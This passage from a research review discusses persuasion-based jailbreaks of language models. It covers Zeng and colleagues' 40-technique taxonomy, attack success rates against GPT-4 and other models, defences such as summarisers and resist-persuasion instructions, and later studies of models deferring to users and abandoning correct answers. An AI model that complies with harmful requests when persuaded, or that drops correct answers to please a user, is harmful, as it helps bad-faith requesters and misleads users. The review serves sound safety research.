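A list of persuasion techniques used for writing doesn't need categories that readers can easily tell apart. Three annotators checked 240 of the reworded requests and judged that 92.9% used the assigned technique correctly. That is much higher than the accuracy any model achieved when labelling Kiva messages, but the annotators had an easier job because they knew which technique to look for and did not have to pick one out of 40.

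The table below shows roughly how the lists correspond. The matches are approximate, and the last column gives examples only.

| Type of appeal | Yang and colleagues, 2019 | Wang and colleagues | Chen and Yang | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and reasons | Concreteness, impact | Logical appeal | Evidence, impact | Evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal |
| Feelings | Emotion | Emotion appeal | Emotion | Positive and negative emotional appeal |
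| Trust in a source | None | Credibility appeal | Credibility | Expert endorsement, authority endorsement |
| Limited time or supply | Scarcity | None | Scarcity | Time pressure, supply scarcity |
| The persuader's own example | Commitment | Self-modeling | Commitment | None |
| A small request before a larger one | None | Foot-in-the-door | None | Foot-in-the-door |
| Ties to a group | Social identity | None | None | Shared values, loyalty appeals |
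| Returning a favour | None | None | Reciprocity | Favor |
| Politeness | None | None | Politeness | None |
| Threats and lies | None | None | None | Threats, false promises, false information |

The most obvious additions are the unethical techniques, which also include spreading rumours and exploiting a weakness. Chen and Yang had limited themselves to requests made in good faith, and advocates on Kiva had little reason to threaten their teammates, but someone trying to get forbidden information out of a model is not acting in good faith. The 2024 list also adds techniques that use known biases in judgement, such as anchoring, and restores appeals to group ties, which Chen and Yang had dropped.

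Some of the shared words have changed meaning. In the 2024 list, "reciprocity" means adapting to the other party's way of speaking rather than returning a favour. "Commitment" returns to Cialdini's sense, so the techniques under that name work on the listener's commitments, not the persuader's.

Zeng and colleagues call a persuasion technique unethical if it harms the person being persuaded. The boundary is debatable, since they count confirmation bias as ethical although it exploits a flaw in people's reasoning. The test also leaves out the purpose of the message, so a logical appeal for bomb-making instructions counts as using an ethical technique. It is unclear how to apply the test when a language model is being persuaded.

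### How much came from Yang's earlier work?

Yang's persuasion work probably influenced the jailbreak paper by Zeng and colleagues a little, mostly through Chen and Yang. Zeng and colleagues name that paper and *Persuasion for Good* as their sources from natural language processing. Chen and Yang had built on the 2019 strategies, which documents an indirect link from the crowdfunding research to the jailbreak paper. The preprint doesn't cite the 2017 Kiva study, the 2019 paper, or the paper by Shaikh and colleagues, although Zeng and colleagues thank Omar Shaikh in the acknowledgements for discussion or feedback.

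The preprint's appendix links every technique to one or more of 20 works from psychology, communication, marketing and related fields, none of them a computational study. Twenty-nine of the 40 techniques are linked at least partly to one of three general works: a review of social influence by Cialdini and Noah Goldstein, Richard Perloff's book *The Dynamics of Persuasion*, and a handbook chapter by James Dillard and Leanne Knobloch. A team that had never read the Kiva papers could have assembled much the same list from these works.

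The 2024 list also lacks the organising idea of Yang's earlier work. Yang and Kraut, and later Chen and Yang, sorted persuasion by whether it appeals to systematic or heuristic processing. Zeng and colleagues instead consider a message's source, content and audience, and they don't cite Chaiken. If they had modelled their list on the crowdfunding studies, they would probably have kept this division.

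The author list also suggests that others led the project. Yang is fourth of six, and the corresponding authors are Zeng, Shi and Ruoxi Jia. The preprint lists its co-supervisors alphabetically, which fits the last two names, Jia and Shi. If Yang were a co-supervisor, her name would come after theirs. Author order is a rough guide to who did what, and it cannot show who suggested an idea in conversation.

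In *Persuasion for Social Good*, Shi reports proposing the study of risks from everyday users and working with a social scientist on the taxonomy. Shi doesn't name the social scientist, but Zhang, a co-author of *Persuasion for Good*, is the most likely candidate. *Persuade AIs* (Shi, 2025) describes the team as a mix of people from AI security, social science and natural language processing. Shi had also worked with Rongwu Xu and others, but not Yang, on a 2023 paper that used persuasive conversations to make language models accept misinformation. Shi's recollections are those of one participant with an interest in the credit, but they agree with the author list and Shi's earlier publications.

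Yang and Shi had plenty of opportunity to exchange ideas. EECS Rising Stars (2023), a programme for early-career researchers, lists Shi as a postdoc in Stanford's natural language processing group, to which Yang also belongs. The publication list *Weiyan Shi* includes another joint paper from 2024, on cultural knowledge for language models. Yang may well have influenced the project in ways that a reference list wouldn't show, but that is an inference from their shared group and joint work.

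Yang's teaching shows that she sees a connection between the subjects. In a 2020 lecture at Princeton, she presented the crowdfunding work as an example of a general method of starting from a social problem and a theory, turning the theory into something measurable, and then evaluating or intervening. The jailbreak paper fits that description reasonably well. In April 2024, the paper was optional reading for a session on framing and persuasion in her Stanford course on computational social science. The syllabus lists it alongside Althoff and colleagues' pizza study, Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, and Cialdini and Goldstein's review. Students would have studied persuading people and persuading models as parts of one topic, though the reading list doesn't show whether one paper inspired another.

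## Can language models be persuaded as people are?

Zeng and colleagues sort earlier jailbreaks by how much each one treats a language model like a person. Some attacks treat the model as an algorithm, for example by adding a string of gibberish found by a computer search. Others treat it as a follower of instructions and ask it to play a role or continue a story. Zeng and colleagues treat it as a communicator that may respond to the same appeals as a person, and they call this humanizing.

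If language models can be persuaded as people are, more people could pose a threat. Finding a gibberish string takes expertise and computing power, but almost anyone can plead, flatter or cite an expert. Zeng and colleagues point to a Reddit user whose emotional appeal had already worked on a chatbot, and they suggest that some people may persuade models without realising it. Their experiments don't show how often ordinary users would succeed, because a language model wrote the messages. In their discussion of ethics, they say that persuasion is hard for most people and that the risk of a widespread attack is relatively low.

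Persuasive rewording usually overcame refusals in Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not in Anthropic's Claude models of the time. "Usually" applies to requests and not to single messages, since the attack on a request counted as a success if any of up to 400 messages drew a fully harmful answer. If every message had the same independent chance of working, a chance of 0.63% would be enough to succeed on 92% of requests:

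1 − (1 − 0.0063)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The real chances varied by request and by message, but a high success rate on this measure is compatible with most messages failing.

Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their findings before publication, and noted that the messages might stop working as a result. They published the list of techniques, withheld the model that wrote the messages, and offered the messages only to researchers who apply.

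### Defences

Zeng and colleagues tried several existing defences and three of their own. The table shows the results for GPT-4, with helpfulness measured on MT-bench, a set of test conversations marked out of 10.

| Defence | Requests on which the attack succeeded | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing the message | 60% | 7.99 |
| Splitting its words into different tokens | 76% | 8.75 |
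| Instruction to resist persuasion | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by an ordinary model | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a model trained for the task | 2% | 6.65 |

The instruction described GPT-4 as a helpful assistant that is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. It barely reduced GPT-4's helpfulness. The summarisers reduced each message to its core request before it reached GPT-4. With the trained summariser, the attack succeeded on one of the 50 test requests, compared with 46 without a defence. But a summary strips out details that a harmless request needs, which probably explains the lower helpfulness scores.

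The 2% figure may be optimistic. The summariser was trained on pairs of plain and persuasive requests produced in the same project, so it was tested on the kind of message it had been trained on. The test messages were also written for undefended models, and an attacker who knew about the summariser could try to write messages that get past it.

### Are all jailbreaks persuasion?

The defences also worked against attacks that don't use ordinary persuasion. On GPT-3.5, the instruction to resist persuasion cut the success rate of gibberish strings from 86% to 0%, and the trained summariser cut it to 8%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, in which case gibberish would be a persuasive message that only a model understands.

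The summariser results give this idea little support. A summariser keeps the core request and removes the surrounding text, and GPT-4 already refused the plain requests. Removing that text would therefore help whether it had persuaded the model, confused it or hidden the request. Paraphrasing, which isn't specific to persuasion, also made persuasive messages less successful.

The instruction is more interesting evidence because it leaves the message intact. But telling a model that it knows right from wrong may just make it more cautious in general. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the instruction with one of the same length that warned against harmful requests without mentioning persuasion. If that worked equally well, resistance to persuasion would not be the explanation.

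The idea that language models can be persuaded as people are also risks becoming true by definition. If persuasion means anything that gets a model to comply, then gibberish that works counts as persuasion, but calling it that doesn't help us predict which defence will work. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, since both of Chaiken's kinds of processing start with a person who understands the message.

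### Persuaded or mistaken?

A guard who knows that a visitor has no pass but lets them in out of pity has been persuaded, while a guard who takes the visitor for an employee has made a mistake. Rewording a request could likewise lead a model to answer despite treating the request as harmful, or to misread its purpose and treat it as harmless. Persuasion and mistakes sometimes overlap, because lies persuade people by causing mistakes. Zeng and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, which look the same in both cases.

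Looking inside the model is one way to separate the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues, including Weiyan Shi, who co-authored the jailbreak paper, compared models' internal states at two points in a prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, harmful requests tended to cluster together even if the model went on to answer them. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse.

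Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the earlier signal concerned harm. They gave models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Shifting the models' internal state in the "harmful" direction changed the answer from no to yes. Shifting it in the "refusal" direction generally didn't change the answer, although it made models refuse ordinary requests.

The harm signal flagged 75% of the persuasive messages that the model Qwen2 had failed to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe messages, flagged 17.8%. So Qwen2 represented most of these requests as harmful and answered anyway, which fits persuasion better than misreading. The signal could partly reflect an alarming topic instead of a harmful purpose, but this is less likely because it was also good at recognising harmless requests that models had wrongly refused. Qwen2 may have misread the remaining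 quarter.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a case that looks more like misreading. They measured similar signals in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, under three other attacks. Role-play left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Disguising a request as computer code suppressed both. Having a language model repeatedly rewrite the request suppressed the harm signal, so the request registered as harmless. This third attack is the closest to persuasive rewording, but Chua and colleagues did not analyze Zeng and colleagues' messages.

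These differences are evidence against a single explanation for all jailbreaks. They also suggest a defence that doesn't require knowing whether a model was persuaded or mistaken. After role-play and rewriting, the harm signal returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it. Chua and colleagues therefore trained the two signals to rise together, both when the model reads a request and when it writes. Average attack success fell by more than three-quarters on both models, and neither refused more harmless requests.

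### Comparing models with people

Kiva lenders received good-faith requests and usually had no objection to them, whereas Zeng and colleagues made bad-faith requests that the models had been trained to refuse. Similar lists of strategies therefore don't imply that people and models are persuaded by the same process.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try their messages on people. They also studied only single messages, although some techniques on their list, such as foot-in-the-door, depend on earlier turns. They leave open whether a longer conversation would gradually weaken a model's resistance or strengthen it after the first refusal.

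Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues had already compared people and a language model directly on milder forms of influence. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), they tested people and OpenAI's GPT-3 for the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable if one has seen it before. A thousand people and a thousand simulated participants rated statements, such as one about the popularity of death metal in Finland. In both groups, first rating a statement for something else, such as interest, raised its later rating for truth. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment showed no similar rise.

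Griffin and colleagues also simulated an experiment on populist news stories that had involved 7,286 people in 15 countries. GPT-3 reproduced several of the results, including the finding that anti-immigrant framing made the news less persuasive, which had surprised the original researchers. It did not reproduce the finding that the effect of populist framing depended on how deprived people felt relative to others.

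Zeng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models understand human communication, but Griffin and colleagues wanted to use models as stand-ins for people, much as drug researchers use mice. GPT-3 filled in ratings for simulated participants, so it could match people by predicting their answers. Safety training did not interfere with this task, so the study cannot show whether the same influences would overcome a refusal.

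### Tests with neutral wording

Zeng and colleagues compared their persuasive messages with plain requests, which are shorter and blunter, so some of the difference in results could come from the added length or context. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) paired each persuasive message with a control of similar length, tone and context. Robert Cialdini, whose principles Yang and Kraut had tested on Kiva, is a co-author.

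The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the control wording and 51.3% of the time with wording that used one of seven persuasion principles. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of these increases were statistically significant. The models responded more as persuasion theory predicts than the Kiva lenders did, since several of the same principles were associated with less lending on Kiva. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

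The 16-point rise applies to borderline requests. The researchers chose drugs for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the study does not show that persuasion would overcome a firm refusal. The three models were also lighter, cheaper ones, and more capable models may respond differently.

Matching the wording does not fully separate persuasion from misreading either. A question from a recognised expert is more likely to have a legitimate purpose than the same question from a stranger, so a model that complies more often with the expert may be deferring to authority or may have lowered its estimate of the harm. Some principles are also hard to match, such as commitment, which needs an earlier exchange that the control conversation lacked.

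*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, found a much larger rise in GPT-4o mini, from about 33% to 72%. The newer models reason before they answer, and their reasoning sometimes included a description of the tactic, such as that the user was trying to butter the model up. This may have helped them resist. But the preliminary study also used an easier request, asking the model to insult the user, so the smaller rise in the newer models is not clear evidence that models have improved.

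### How much does the appeal add?

Models often change their answers without any persuasion technique. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave nine models multiple-choice questions on knowledge and safety. They then argued against each answer over three turns, pushing the model towards a wrong answer if it had been right and towards the right answer if it had been wrong. Some messages only stated the new answer, while others also made an appeal using one of six techniques from Zeng and colleagues' list.

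In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the bare statement overturned 32% of correct answers, and the appeals overturned between 34% and 41%. In seven smaller open models, the bare statement overturned 76%, and none of the appeals overturned more. Most of the effect therefore came from contradicting the model. This response looks more like following a rule of thumb, such as deferring to the user, than like weighing an argument.

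If models weighed arguments well, they would give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, and the bare statement corrected 78% of their wrong answers, but they may have been less sure of those answers to begin with. On the safety questions, five of the seven open models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

In the same experiment, Zeng and colleagues found GPT-4 more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 in early rounds and suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade. But after three rounds, persuasion had worked on GPT-4 for only one more request in 50 than on GPT-3.5. Capability alone doesn't predict how a model will respond. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o held on to correct answers better than GPT-4o mini, while newer versions of three open models gave up correct answers on safety more often than their predecessors.

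Opinions can shift even more easily. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, asked three small models for their positions on controversial questions before and after a conversation. The table shows how often models switched sides and still held the new position after several unrelated questions.

| Model | No persuasion tactic | Five persuasion tactics (range) |
|---|---|---|
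| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 63% to 69% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33% | 42% to 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 66% to 81% |

GPT-4.1 nano changed its position about two-thirds of the time under persuasion, but this was at most 18 percentage points more often than without persuasion (middle column). In Llama, every tactic made a lasting switch less likely. A model that changes sides this often without persuasion hardly has a position to begin with, so it is doubtful that "persuaded" is the right word.

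### Training models to accept good arguments

Models trained never to change their answers would resist misleading arguments, but they would also reject corrections. For *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two smaller models debate trivia questions. They scored each reply by whether it was correct and by how many correct answers followed it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. The training data was split equally between cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it.

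Before training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation in 61% of test cases. Balanced training reduced this to 23%, and training only to resist reduced it to 15%. But on a test that mixed misleading and corrective arguments equally, only balanced training consistently improved performance, raising average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%. The trained models changed their answers when they assigned the alternative a higher probability than their own answer, and the other speaker's apparent confidence had little effect. Comparing probabilities is closer to systematic processing than deferring to the speaker is, but a model can do it without evaluating the argument for either answer.

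Tan and colleagues tried a similar approach on Llama-3.1-8B, including on safety questions.

| Version of the model | Safety: right answers lost | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers lost | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| With an instruction to be cautious | 81% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Trained only to resist | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
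| Trained on both | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions but left the model easy to mislead on general knowledge. The instruction helped far less than the one Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4, perhaps because this model is much smaller or the task is different.

Neither training method has an obvious equivalent for jailbreaks. A multiple-choice question has a right answer, so training can reward a model for reaching it. But the right response to a sensitive request can depend on who is asking and why, which the model usually cannot check. Zeng and colleagues give the example of detailed information about drug smuggling, which the police may need to prevent smuggling and a smuggler could use to carry it out.
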